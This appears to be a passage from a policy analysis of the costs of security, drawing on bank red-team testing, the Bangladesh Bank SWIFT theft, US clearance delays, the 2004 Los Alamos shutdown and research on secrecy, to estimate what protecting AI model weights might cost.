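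The most demanding requirement is a simulated attack modeled on real attackers. The Bank of England started a program of these tests, called CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a common European method in 2018. Since January 2025, European Union law has required the most important financial institutions to take such a test at least every three years, the same interval that American law sets for mock attacks on nuclear plants.

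To begin a test, the bank and the authority agree on which functions matter most, such as payments. A specialist firm then studies which groups are likely to attack the bank and how they work, and uses this intelligence to write scenarios. Hired testers carry out the scenarios against the bank's live systems for at least twelve weeks. Only a handful of people at the bank know about the test, so its defenders respond as they would to real intruders. Afterward the testers and defenders replay the attack together, and the bank must write a plan to fix what went wrong.

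Such a test is much better evidence of security than a budget, because it shows whether people notice an intruder and act in time. Guards at Y-12 had the equipment in 2012 but failed to do this. However, the testers work under contract, and the European method forbids them to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, as a foreign intelligence service might. A bank that does well has shown that it can resist a skilled hacking team for a few months, which is less than RAND's SL5 requires.

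### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

The best-documented state-backed bank theft happened at Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016. American prosecutors later charged North Korean hackers who they said worked for the country's military intelligence service. The hackers sent employees emails that appeared to come from job applicants and spent about a year inside the network. Bangladeshi police said the bank had no firewall and used cheap second-hand equipment to connect its computers.

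The hackers targeted the bank's connection to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. They used stolen credentials to send 35 transfer orders, totaling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh kept part of its reserves. They also altered the SWIFT software in Dhaka and disabled the printer that would have produced a paper record.

The New York Fed stopped 30 of the orders, partly because an address in them happened to match a name on a sanctions list. Another $20 million went to Sri Lanka and came back after a bank questioned a misspelled name. The remaining $81 million reached the Philippines, where much of it disappeared into casinos. By the end of 2016 Bangladesh had recovered only about $15 million of it.

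SWIFT, a cooperative owned by its member banks, had left each member to secure its own computers. After the theft it wrote a set of security controls, of which 16 were mandatory at first and 25 by 2024. Members must separate the machines that handle SWIFT messages from the rest of their network, limit administrators' accounts, require multi-factor authentication and check their software for tampering. They must confirm each year that they comply, and an independent assessor must now support the claim. SWIFT also began offering each bank a daily report of its payments through a separate channel, so that thieves could no longer hide payments by falsifying the local records.

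These measures closely match the steps of the attack, and most are inexpensive for a bank that already has a competent security team. They did not end the thefts. American prosecutors have accused the same North Korean group of later attacks on banks in Taiwan, Chile, India and Malta, though the reported losses were smaller. The group seems to have moved part of its effort to easier targets. The FBI says it stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025.

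### How far the comparison holds

Most people who attack banks want money and will go elsewhere if a theft is no longer profitable. Often they don't need to break any software. Cybernews reported that the Italian private bank Fideuram transferred €95 million to fraudsters who impersonated senior executives and a lawyer. States have also attacked banks to disrupt them. Between 2011 and 2013, hackers working for Iranian companies flooded the websites of dozens of American financial firms with traffic, and some customers could not reach their accounts. The websites recovered once the traffic stopped, and the attackers took no money.

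A bank can usually survive a theft, too. It can recall some payments, as the Sri Lankan case shows. It can also insure against part of the loss and pay for the rest out of profit. Bank of America earned $8.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, excluding a $1.2 billion penalty over its money-laundering controls. A loss the size of Bangladesh's $81 million would have been 1 percent of those earnings.

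A bank can therefore reasonably stop adding protection once the next million dollars would prevent less than a million dollars of expected losses. An AI developer can't make that calculation in the same way, because nobody can recall a copied model, the thief can keep using it for years, and much of the harm may fall on people other than the developer. For a company defending against a state, the banks' 0.7 to 0.9 percent of revenue is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of the spending needed.

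However, an AI developer might get more protection per dollar than a bank, because it can concentrate on its stored weights. A bank has to protect thousands of applications, many of them decades old, along with branches, cash machines and millions of customer accounts. Concentrating on the weights would do much less to protect the developer's research ideas.

### Does security slow banks down?

The Deloitte and IANS surveys measure money and staff, but neither gives a figure for the time that security rules take from other work. On this subject, the 2020 Deloitte report only advises security teams to avoid being seen as a roadblock to innovation. No measurements are available of how much security delays a bank's software releases, so the delay can't be compared with the bank's security budget.

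JPMorgan's account of its own speed is encouraging but weak evidence. Piepszak wrote to shareholders that the bank now turns ideas into products in weeks or months instead of years, and she credited modern systems and AI. She had reason to present the bank favorably, and even if she is right, the bank might have been faster with lighter controls.

Research on software teams in general provides some indirect evidence. Google's 2019 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, based on a survey of about a thousand people who work in software, found that teams that needed a manager or committee outside the team to approve each change were 2.6 times as likely as other teams to be among the slowest and least reliable performers. It found no sign that outside approval led to fewer failed changes. But organizations that were already slow may have been more likely to set up approval committees, and the committees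 were not there only for security.

Some individual decisions also had hidden costs. JPMorgan began blocking other companies' AI agents from retail customers' accounts, according to Cybernews. Customers could no longer have those agents pay their bills. Dimon said in 2026 that hundreds of JPMorgan employees were working full time on the flaws that AI had exposed, according to TechRadar's *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* (2026). If the bank moved them from other software projects, it lost that work as well as paying their salaries.

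## How much working time goes to clearances, inspections and shutdowns?

The US government partly measures how much working time its clearance system takes, which banks don't do for their security rules. It publishes how many days people wait for a security clearance. Auditors and industry committees have also tried to estimate the cost of idle staff, inspections and a ten-month shutdown, but those estimates are less reliable than the counts of days.

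### How a clearance works

An employer with classified work must sponsor anyone who applies for a clearance, and the process then has three phases. During initiation, the new hire fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, debts, foreign contacts and arrests, and the employer submits it. During the investigation, government staff or contractors check police, credit and official records. For Top Secret, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. During adjudication, officials weigh the findings against written criteria and decide whether the person is eligible.

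The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most of the investigations. ClearanceJobs reported the agency's average times for defense contractors' new hires in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (April to June).

| Phase | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

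Deciding a clearance case now takes four months, longer than investigating it. Reading a finished file does not take that long, so the case presumably spends most of the four months in a queue.

For October to December 2025, DCSA had reported an average of 156 days for Secret clearances and 227 for Top Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Those figures covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, while the newer ones cover all of them. This change could explain the whole increase for Top Secret, because if the slowest tenth of cases averaged 400 days, including them would raise the average from 227 days to 244. To explain the whole increase for Secret, the slowest tenth would have to average about 570 days, so some of that increase is probably real.

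Across the government, the wait in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 averaged 109 days for moderate-risk positions, which include those requiring a Secret clearance, and 220 days for high-risk positions, which include those requiring Top Secret. The goals were 40 and 75 days, according to *What DCSA Actually Does*, a post on a job site for cleared workers.

DCSA has since sped up its investigations. In the fastest 90 percent of cases, high-risk investigations fell from 157 to 60 days and moderate-risk ones from 68 to 40, according to *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q3)* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees the government's vetting reforms. But pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third fiscal quarter, so the gains may not last.

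These statistics contain errors. GAO reported in December 2025 that some figures on clearance times were inaccurate, partly because of a DCSA calculation error, and that part of the initiation phase went unmeasured. Jones notes in *DCSA Processing Times* that the council changed one quarter's government-wide figure for Secret clearances from 104 to 92 days without mentioning the revision.

Long waits for clearances date back to at least the 1990s. In 1994 the Joint Security Commission found that the Defense Department's investigators took an average of 149 days to complete a Top Secret case, while their customers wanted it done in 65. In 1999 GAO reviewed 530 investigations and found that half had taken at least 204 days. By 2004 a clearance was taking 400 to 500 days, according to The Washington Times (2004), and the backlog was as high as 270,000.

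The investigation itself can go much faster. In the early 1990s the government's personnel office sold investigations that took 35, 75 or 120 days, at different prices. One large special access program used a private firm that averaged 34 days, though the firm dropped some cases when it found serious problems, which would have lowered its average. The Commission doubted that private firms could handle a large volume. Still, a well-funded project with priority might wait much less than the official averages.

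### What the waiting costs

Contractors used to call the places where employees waited for security clearances "holding tanks". Some employees did minor tasks there and others read magazines. A 1990 report to President George H. W. Bush estimated that holding tanks cost 14 major defense firms $116 million a year in salaries and lost profits, according to the Los Angeles Times.

The same report to the President put the security costs of 14 large aerospace companies at $0.8 billion. If these were the same companies, which seems likely, waiting added about 14 percent to their visible security costs. Hidden and visible security costs can rarely be compared this way, but the 14 percent covers only one kind of hidden cost and relies on the companies' own estimates.

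The Commission assumed that an idle worker cost $250 a day. One firm told it that 57 employees in the Washington area had waited six to nine months, at a cost of $2.6 million. That is about $46,000 each, or roughly $290 per working day, so the assumption looks reasonable. At $250 a day, the $116 million would pay for about 1,850 people idle for a year. The 14 firms must have employed several hundred thousand people, so waiting took well under 1 percent of their staff time.

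The national totals are less convincing. GAO's *Faster Processing Of DOD Personnel Security Clearances Could Avoid Millions In Losses* (1981) estimated that delays could cost the government as much as $920 million in 1982. The estimate drew on an industry study, and $580 million of it was for the Defense Department's own staff. In 1994 the Commission gave the figure as $980 million wasted annually, and ten years later the Washington Times wrote that nearly $1 billion had been wasted each year. Both treated an upper estimate for a single future year as an actual yearly loss.

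The Commission put the total loss from waiting for clearances at a maximum of "several billion dollars" for fiscal 1994. Even $2 billion would mean 8 million idle days at $250 each. Investigations took 84 days longer than desired, so if each worker lost that many days, about 95,000 people would have had to be unable to do any of their work. Many people waiting for a clearance can do something useful, so the real loss was probably much lower.

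The shortage of cleared workers also raises their pay. In 2004 the clearance backlog was adding 15 percent to the salaries of people who already had clearances, according to the Washington Times. The hypothetical contractor in the first section had a payroll of $320 million and operating costs of $800 million. If all its employees needed clearances and earned that premium, it would pay about $42 million more than for uncleared staff, or 5 percent of its operating costs. That is well above its entire $24 million security bill, and it would be recorded as ordinary wages.

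Moving people who already have clearances can be slow too. In the best-known example, the Defense Intelligence Agency had completed 32 of 170 transfers after six months. If the other 138 people had sat idle throughout, the loss would have been about $4.3 million at the Commission's rate. Most of them probably kept working on something else, so the main effect was a late start on the new contract. Within the Defense Department, accepting an existing clearance now takes up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. However, the government now monitors cleared people's records continuously, and an unresolved alert can still stall a move into a special access program.

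### A project that doubles its staff in a year

Industry-wide averages don't show how much working time a fast-growing organization loses. Suppose a project starts the year with 1,000 cleared employees and hires another 1,000 at an even pace. Each new hire is paid from the start of the clearance process but can do no useful work until it ends. The project averages 1,500 employees over the year, so it pays for 1,500 staff-years.

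If each hire waits *w* years, the project loses

1,000 × (*w* − *w*²/2)

staff-years during that year. The second term removes the part of the waiting that falls in the following year. With the 2026 average for Top Secret, *w* is 243/365, or 0.67, and the project loses 444 staff-years, or 30 percent of the time it pays for.

The government can shorten the wait by granting provisional access, which lets somebody start work after a review of their questionnaire, fingerprints and the most informative record checks, while the full investigation continues. The council calls this a preliminary determination and estimates that about 80 percent of people in vetting don't have to wait for the final decision. Its target for most high-risk positions is 45 days by the end of fiscal 2028.

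| Assumption | Staff-years lost | Share of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone waits 243 days (Top Secret) | 444 | 30% |
| Everyone waits 197 days (Secret) | 394 | 26% |
| 80% start after 45 days, the rest wait 243 days | 181 | 12% |
| As above, but people who are waiting work at half their usual value | 91 | 6% |

Provisional access cuts the loss by more than half, and giving the remaining people useful unclassified work halves it again. The last two rows are optimistic for secret work because the 45 days is a target, only about half of the agencies supplied data for the 80 percent figure, and it includes many jobs that involve no secrets.

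The loss continues after hiring stops, because with a 243-day wait, 666 of the new employees would still be waiting at the end of the year. Once the project reaches a steady size, the share of staff who are idle is roughly the yearly hiring rate multiplied by the wait in years. A project that replaces 10 percent of its people each year would have 6.7 percent of its staff waiting for Top Secret clearances, or 1.2 percent if everyone got provisional access after 45 days.

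An employer could avoid paying idle people by making the job conditional on the clearance, but the work would start just as late, and some of the best candidates would take other jobs in the meantime.

Provisional access lets people see sensitive material before their background checks are finished. The Commission's evidence suggests the risk is modest, because most of the serious damage over the previous twenty years had come from people who already had clearances, and very few people had applied intending to spy. But that evidence comes from a system that screened people first, which may have discouraged foreign agents from applying. A project that expects a state to plant agents among its applicants would have more reason to worry about the first few months of access.

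### Inspections and briefings

In one year the Pentagon sent 55 security inspection teams to Pratt & Whitney's jet engine plant in Connecticut, and each stayed for an average of eight days. If those were working days, that is 440 team-days of inspection, or nearly two teams on site on an average working day. Different offices were checking compliance with different rules, and sometimes several teams arrived on the same day.

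The inspections probably took up only a small share of the plant's working time. If each team had occupied five employees full time, the inspections would have used 2,200 working days, or a year's work for about nine people at a plant that employed thousands. Much of that time would have come from security staff, whose wages the company already counted as security spending. The repeated interruptions to engineers and managers may have been a greater burden, but nobody seems to have measured them.

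The Los Angeles Times figure of $80 million a year for Grumman's security briefings also needs checking, because it implies a cost of about $380 per employee hour. Los Alamos, which employs many senior scientists, valued its staff time at only about $100 an hour twelve years later.

The 840 hours a day are believable. They equal the full-time work of 105 people, or about 0.5 percent of a workforce of roughly 20,000. At $50 an hour, they would have cost $10.5 million a year. The $80 million was about 2.4 percent of Grumman's annual sales of around $3.3 billion, which is within the Commission's range of 1 to 3 percent for all direct security costs of ordinary classified programs. The newspaper may therefore have reported the company's total security cost as the cost of the briefings, though that is a guess.

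Harry Volz, Grumman's security chief, sat on the Joint Security Commission and co-chaired the committee of officials and contractors that was trying to simplify the rules. That committee gave the newspaper the Pratt & Whitney figures. The best-known complaints therefore came partly from people campaigning to change the system, who may have chosen the most striking cases.

### The Los Alamos shutdown of 2004

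On July 7, 2004, staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that, according to laboratory officials, employees in both cases had ignored procedures and then tried to cover up what had happened. On July 16 the director stopped all work at the laboratory except for activities he considered critical.

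The shutdown was also a response to safety and security problems that had been getting worse for some time. The laboratory had recorded 98 reportable safety, security and environmental incidents in the year to June 2004, up from 81 in fiscal 2002. Workers had inhaled toxic vapors, and others had narrowly escaped electrocution.

Managers and officials from NNSA, which oversees the laboratory, divided the laboratory's work into 384 activities and sorted them by risk. For low-risk activities, such as office work and unclassified computing, supervisors had to meet employees individually and check that each had finished the required reading and training. Riskier activities needed a self-assessment, a review board and approval from both the director and NNSA. Any activity that used classified disks or removable drives also needed approval from the Deputy Secretary of Energy.

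| Approved to resume by | Low risk (341 activities) | Moderate risk (25) | High risk (18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 31, 2004 | 75% | Not stated | Not stated |
| August 18, 2004 | 100% | Not stated | Not stated |
| October 25, 2004 | 100% | 83% | 21% |
| December 16, 2004 | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| February 3, 2005 | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| May 27, 2005 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The shutdown officially lasted 315 days, but most kinds of work stopped for about a month or less. The reviews turned up 430 problems that staff had to fix before restarting and another 3,047 that could wait.

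The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million. NNSA gave $370 million, which it called an upper bound. The difference comes mainly from overhead and from how each treated units that had partly resumed work.

GAO illustrated the first point with an imaginary unit that has labor costs of $10,000 a day and spends 40 percent of its time on low-risk work, 50 percent on moderate-risk work and 10 percent on high-risk work. Under the laboratory's method, the estimated loss fell to $6,000 a day once low-risk work resumed and to $1,000 once moderate-risk work also resumed. Under NNSA's method, it stayed at $10,000 a day until the last high-risk activity restarted.

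| Cost, $ million | Laboratory | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Labor on research programs | 74 | 196 |
| Support labor | 23 | Included in overhead |
| Materials, subcontractors and other costs | 24 | 20 |
| Overhead for programs that had stopped | 0 | 154 |
| Total | 121 | 370 |

The laboratory's own method would have given about $155 million if it had included overhead for the stopped programs. That figure still leaves out some costs, such as the time of 15 people who spent four months or more on the review board. But NNSA's $370 million total includes a great deal of ordinary work by people who had gone back to their jobs, so the true cost was probably closer to $155 million.

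No better figure is available because the laboratory never recorded how its staff spent the time. Its finance chief said that doing so would have required more than 4,000 new accounting codes and taken people away from restarting work. When NNSA later asked employees to correct their time records, the laboratory replied that this would take over 16,000 hours, cost $1.6 million and probably not improve the estimate.

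Both sides also had money at stake. The University of California ran the laboratory under contract, and the government could refuse to reimburse costs it considered improper. NNSA announced that it planned to withhold $14.3 million. University officials said the government's estimate included millions of dollars in costs that the closure had not caused, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC May Have to Chip In for Lab Closure*.

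Los Alamos had operating costs of about $2 billion in fiscal 2004, so the estimates of the shutdown's cost range from 6 to 18.5 percent of that year's spending. One such shutdown a decade would cost an average of 0.6 to 1.9 percent of annual spending.

Managers limited the effect of the lost time on weapons schedules by obtaining exemptions for urgent tests, sending scientists to other laboratories, dropping less important tests and using up slack in their schedules. The final design review for the refurbished W76, a submarine warhead, was three months late, and an X-ray facility was delayed by six months. Program managers said they had recovered from almost all the delays by the end of fiscal 2005. They had an incentive to be optimistic about their own programs, but Navy officials agreed that the main warhead dates would hold.

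Los Alamos's supercomputers stayed on throughout the shutdown, and scientists at Livermore could use them, but a security rule kept Los Alamos's own scientists from doing classified computing until the middle of September. They missed three of that year's 13 simulation milestones and worked overtime to catch up.

The two missing disks had never existed. Staff had entered inventory numbers for them by mistake, and the employees responsible later falsified records to hide it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that the laboratory's director told Congress somebody had signed an inventory sheet without taking an inventory. The laboratory, which fired two people, might have found the mistake quickly without the false sheet.

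The search led to some lasting improvements. Los Alamos left itself fewer items to lose by destroying about 15,000 classified disks and drives, and it moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 libraries run by security specialists.

Costs at other Energy Department sites give a rough idea of what the disk problem alone might have cost Los Alamos. On July 23 the Deputy Secretary ordered every site that used the most sensitive classified disks and drives to stop using them until it had counted them all. Almost all the sites were working normally again within six weeks. The sites other than Los Alamos reported total costs of $13.2 million, about a ninth of what Los Alamos estimated for itself. GAO could not verify those reports, and Los Alamos had more to put right. But the comparison suggests that most of the cost at Los Alamos came from stopping the whole laboratory and reviewing its safety, and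 much less from looking for two disks.

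## Does restricting information slow research?

Clearance waits and shutdowns keep people from working, while rules that restrict information let them work but without something a colleague in another group already knows. Szilard thought such rules had delayed the atomic bomb, while Groves thought they made people more efficient. Economists have since used patents and archives to measure some of the losses. The best evidence for Groves's view comes from secret aircraft programs.

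### Lost conversations and saved meetings

Secrecy can make people repeat work. Around 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out that two people could exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. American academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977, and their version now protects payments on the internet. GCHQ acknowledged its discovery only in 1997. The duplicated effort was small, but for several years only GCHQ had the idea, and it had little use for it.

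Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can catch a mistake. Suppose each expert who reads a design has a 20 percent chance of spotting a particular error. Three cleared colleagues would all miss it 51 percent of the time, but twenty readers would all miss it only about 1 percent of the time.

Compartmentalization prevents far more conversations than managers may realize. A hundred researchers make 4,950 possible pairs. If they work in ten closed groups of ten, only 450 pairs can discuss their work, which rules out 91 percent of possible conversations. Most of those would have been useless, but nobody knows beforehand which ones. Some good researchers will also prefer an employer that lets them publish.

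By the same arithmetic, secrecy can also save time. If each of the hundred researchers spent half an hour a week with every colleague, they would each spend almost fifty hours a week in conversation. A small closed team avoids most of that. Secret programs also tend to have fewer reviewers, and officials sometimes exempt them from ordinary oversight. Whether secrecy speeds up or slows down research overall probably depends on whether managers can tell in advance who needs to know what, which was easier at the Oak Ridge plants than at the Los Alamos laboratories.

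### Patents the government kept secret

During the Second World War, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret and could delay the patent. It issued about 11,200 such orders, covering roughly one application in 25. On November 30, 1945, officials canceled nearly all the orders still in force. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to study the effects of secrecy. He found records of 8,475 of the secret applications. His comparison group included about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open. He excluded the Manhattan Project's patents, which mostly stayed secret after the war.

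He first asked whether firms left the fields where they had received secrecy orders. For each firm and technology, he calculated the share of wartime applications that became secret and compared the firm's patenting before and after the war.

| Firms | Change in the chance of filing any patent in the same field, 1946–50 |
|---|---|
| All | −27 points |
| Without government research contracts | −40 points |
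| With government research contracts | No detectable change |
| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 points |

These figures compare a firm whose applications in a field had all been made secret with one that had almost none made secret. If the effect were proportional to the share made secret, a firm with a quarter of its applications secret would have been about 7 points less likely to file, but the effect came mainly from the firms with the highest shares. Across all firms, the effect was still 25 points in the late 1950s.

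Gross could not tell whether these firms invented less or only patented less. He leans toward less invention because small firms changed the most, and large firms would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets. Besides the freedom to talk about their inventions, the firms lost patent protection and, in many cases, the chance to sell the product. At the chemical company Du Pont, about 10 percent of the new chemical terms from ordinary patents appeared in the product catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. The difference had disappeared by 1949. A company that chooses to keep its own methods secret avoids these losses because it can still use and sell what it invents.

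Gross's second test, which bears more directly on lost ideas, measured how often later patents cited the secret ones. He compared patents by filing date because officials had picked the more important inventions for secrecy, which would have made secrecy look beneficial in a simple comparison. An application filed in late 1940 could stay secret for about five years, and one filed in early 1945 for less than a year.

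Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were 13 percentage points more likely ever to be cited than those filed in 1940, after allowing for differences between ordinary patents of the same years and fields. The 1945 patents also received about 1.65 times as many citations, so the longer secrecy of the 1940 patents cut their citations by roughly 40 percent. Firms' citations of their own secret patents showed no such difference, as one would expect if the cause was that outsiders could not see the patents. The gap came mostly from citing patents filed three or four years after the secret one, so secrecy reduced outsiders' follow-up work for a few years rather than permanently.

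Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations to patents from the government's own research contractors, who could ask permission to share inventions with military suppliers. This may be the most relevant result for a secret project. The estimate is imprecise and consistent with a loss of up to about 6 points, but it suggests that secrecy does less damage when people with access to the secret can still communicate with each other.

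Secrecy did keep the inventions hidden. New technical words from the titles of secret patents did not begin to spread faster than other new words, in books or in other patents, until 1945. The total harm to American invention is unknown. It may have been limited, since the fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly both before and after the war, but Gross had no clean comparison group for the whole economy.

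Two other studies examined researchers who lost access to other people's results. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied the First World War, which cut off Allied scientists from those in Germany and its allies. Scientists who had relied on the best foreign research then published fewer papers in leading journals than those who had relied on research from home. The loss was twice as large for those who had relied on the top 1 percent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 percent. A restriction may therefore do most of its harm by hiding a small number of results.

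The company Celera used contracts to restrict the use of its human gene data for up to two years, until a public project decoded the same genes. Williams (2013) found that these restrictions reduced later research and product development on those genes by 20 to 30 percent. Sampat and Williams (2019) found that patents on human genes had no important effect on follow-up research. One possible reason for the difference is that patents publish the details, but Celera's contracts also differed from patents in other ways.

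### Paperwork at a Soviet security office

Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, measured the burden of secrecy on the organization that keeps the secrets. Soviet offices made a record whenever somebody typed, sent, received, stored or burned a classified document. The ledgers were secret too, so officials also had to account for them. When one department of the KGB, the Soviet security service, changed hands in Lithuania in 1965, the handover list covered 1,400 pages of documents in files and 2,600 pages of correspondence ledgers.

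Harrison used the Hoover Institution's electronic catalog of microfilmed files from the Lithuanian KGB. He excluded case files on individuals and sorted the remaining 3,433 management files by keywords in their descriptions. Accounting for secrets made up 34 percent of the files opened between 1954 and 1982, compared with 20 percent for police work.

That percentage is a share of surviving files, not of working time, and it depends on which files are counted. Secrecy paperwork made up 23 percent of the management files for the whole period from 1940 to 1991. Adding the 1,880 case files Harrison left out would cut that to about 15 percent, but he thinks the KGB burned many ledgers that would have raised the share.

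His other numbers allow a rough estimate of the time involved. In 1973 about 1.3 million secret items went in and out of the offices, or about 1,000 for each employee. If each item took five minutes to log and sign for, which is an assumption, that would be 83 hours a year per employee, or nearly 5 percent of an 1,800-hour working year. The estimate leaves out monthly inventories and the time staff spent searching for missing documents, but it shows how 34 percent of the files could account for a much smaller share of the work.

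For comparison, Harrison calculated that US government spending on protecting classified information in 2010 equaled 3.1 percent of what it spent on staff in its main secret-keeping departments ($5.7 billion compared with $184.6 billion). He also noted that London's police spent about 5 percent of their budget on paperwork not linked to particular incidents. He concluded that the Soviet burden was about ten times as heavy, but he was comparing a share of files with shares of money. Under the five-minute assumption, most of the difference disappears.

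Harrison was cautious about applying the 34 percent even to other Soviet agencies, because few had as high a proportion of secret work as the KGB. Lithuania's KGB also did no research. His later book, *Secret Leviathan*, has a chapter on what he calls the secrecy tax.

### The American weapons laboratories after 1999

In 1999 investigators accused Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born physicist at Los Alamos, of passing nuclear secrets to China. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified data, and prosecutors dropped the other 58. In May 2000 two hard drives with weapons data went missing at the laboratory and turned up more than a month later in a place investigators had already searched twice. The Department of Energy responded with new security rules across all its laboratories, including those that did no classified work.

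Many officials worried about foreign researchers in particular. The National Academies' *Balancing Scientific Openness and National Security Controls at the Nuclear Weapons Laboratories* (1999) warned that a response focused on these researchers could do great damage without finding the real source of the espionage. Los Alamos National Laboratory made a similar argument in 2002. With very few exceptions, only cleared US citizens could see classified material, so the remaining risk came from conversations between foreign researchers and cleared colleagues.

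In October 2000 the Secretary of Energy set up the Commission on Science and Security, chaired by John Hamre, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense. Its 19 members came from science, defense, intelligence, law enforcement and universities, so its criticisms did not come only from scientists. In May 2002 the commission reported that cooperation between scientists and security staff had been "badly damaged". It also found that the Department of Energy's security spending had no underlying rationale and did not account for the scientific opportunities lost because of security measures.

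The commission did not estimate it either, at least in its summary, which has no figures for lost staff, time or discoveries. The Secretary had asked the members to reject the idea that more security must mean worse science, so they looked for ways to have both strong security and good science rather than measuring how much one reduces the other.

Hamre went further in his own account, *Science and Security at Risk*, in Issues in Science and Technology, where he wrote that the new measures had contributed to a fall in morale, most of all at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, where the crackdowns were harshest. He described a breakdown of trust in which security staff saw scientists as people who had to be controlled by detailed rules, and scientists saw the rules as a show of compliance. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, both former members of Congress, had said in an earlier review of the missing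 hard drives that morale and productivity at Los Alamos had been devastated, though they also blamed a wildfire that had forced the laboratory to evacuate that spring.

There is little evidence on recruitment. Hamre feared that the laboratories could lose top scientists, but he gave no count of departures. His one staffing figure is that foreign students at the unclassified laboratories rose from 16 to 19 percent of total staff between 1996 and 2000. He used it to show how much the laboratories depended on foreigners. It doesn't show that the scare drove them away, though most of the period came before the scare. The signs of trouble were clearer among Asian-American scientists. Two scholarly associations urged their members not to apply to the weapons laboratories, and The New York Times reported in July 2000 that Asian scientists were avoiding jobs there. They objected to suspicion based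 on ancestry, which a laboratory could avoid while still keeping its secrets.

The department said it had begun to carry out 39 of the commission's 45 recommendations, according to the American Institute of Physics. The argument over foreign researchers continued, and a later National Academies review held that the country could not sustain the size of its research effort without a steady inflow of them. By 2025 the debate was mostly about universities. In the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), the roundtable's co-chairs reported wide agreement that universities had made progress both in containing foreign threats and in defending the recruitment of foreign talent. This is a judgment by participants, as is most of the evidence from 1999 to 2002.

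### Why was the F-117 so fast?

The F-117 stealth fighter is the strongest counterexample to the claim that secrecy slows work. Lockheed's Skunk Works had already flown a small secret demonstrator when the Air Force ordered the full aircraft in November 1978. The F-117 first flew in June 1981 and entered service in October 1983, 59 months after the order. The government did not admit that it existed until November 1988. The program cost about $6.6 billion, including $2 billion for development, and produced 59 operational aircraft.

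Other aircraft from the same era help to separate secrecy from the other possible causes.

| Aircraft | Secret during development? | Development order | First flight | In service | Months from order to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 fighter | No | January 1975 | December 1976 | October 1980 | 69 |
| F-117 | Yes | November 1978 | June 1981 | October 1983 | 59 |
| B-2 bomber | Yes | October 1981 | July 1989 | April 1997 | 186 |
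| A-12 attack aircraft | Yes | January 1988 | Never | Canceled January 1991 | None |

The F-16, an open program that also started from a demonstrator, took only ten months longer than the F-117. The B-2 and the A-12 were stealth aircraft developed under special access rules, like the F-117, and neither program was fast. The comparison is crude, because the B-2 was far larger and the end of the Cold War reduced the urgency, but it suggests that secrecy alone does not make programs fast.

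Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996), in *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs*, tested the common claim that "black" programs buy weapons more efficiently. They thought the F-117's circumstances were unlikely to recur in full, but recommended that other programs give the program office more authority to make decisions and set only a very few performance requirements in the contract. These practices don't require secrecy, but they do require trust between the government and the contractor. Smith et al. pointed out that the controls waived for the F-117 existed largely because that trust was usually missing.

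The engineers also avoided unnecessary invention by taking the engines from the F/A-18 and the flight control computers from the F-16. They concentrated on the shape and the coating that hid the aircraft from radar.

Secrecy may still have helped the F-117 program indirectly. Few people in Congress or the Pentagon knew about the aircraft, so few could ask for changes, and officials might not have waived the usual controls on a public program. Secrecy can thus free a weapons program from oversight. A private company with few outside reviewers already has much of that freedom and would gain less from secrecy.

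The A-12 program shows the danger of having fewer reviewers. In April 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told Congress the program was in good shape. About two months later the contractors admitted they could not meet the schedule or the price, and Cheney canceled the aircraft the following January. Secrecy left fewer people able to give an earlier warning, though it was probably not the only reason the warning came late, since people hide bad news in open programs too.

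Secrecy also made the F-117 program more expensive and harder on its pilots. Construction, much of it at a remote airfield at Tonopah in Nevada, cost about $295 million, or 4.5 percent of the program's cost. An existing base would have needed some of that work too, so the hidden base added at most 4.5 percent. Until the government acknowledged the aircraft, crews flew it almost entirely at night and commuted to Tonopah by air each week, which tired the pilots and limited their training.

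### Can any of these percentages be carried to another field?

A percentage from one field applies to another only if it measures the same thing in both. Estimating productivity loss requires a figure for the output of the people working inside the secret program.

| Effect | Kind of evidence | Size | What the figure is a share of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms left fields where their patents became secret | Measured | Up to 27 points | Chance of filing any patent in the field |
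| Outsiders built less on patents that stayed secret longer | Measured | 13 points | Chance that a later patent cites the invention |
| Less work on genes that Celera restricted | Measured | 20 to 30% | Later research and products, by everyone |
| Secrecy paperwork at the Lithuanian KGB | Measured | 34% | Surviving management files |
| Lower morale and trust at weapons laboratories | Testimony | None given | Not applicable |
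| Faster work on the F-117 | One case, several causes | 10 months faster than the F-16 | Not applicable |

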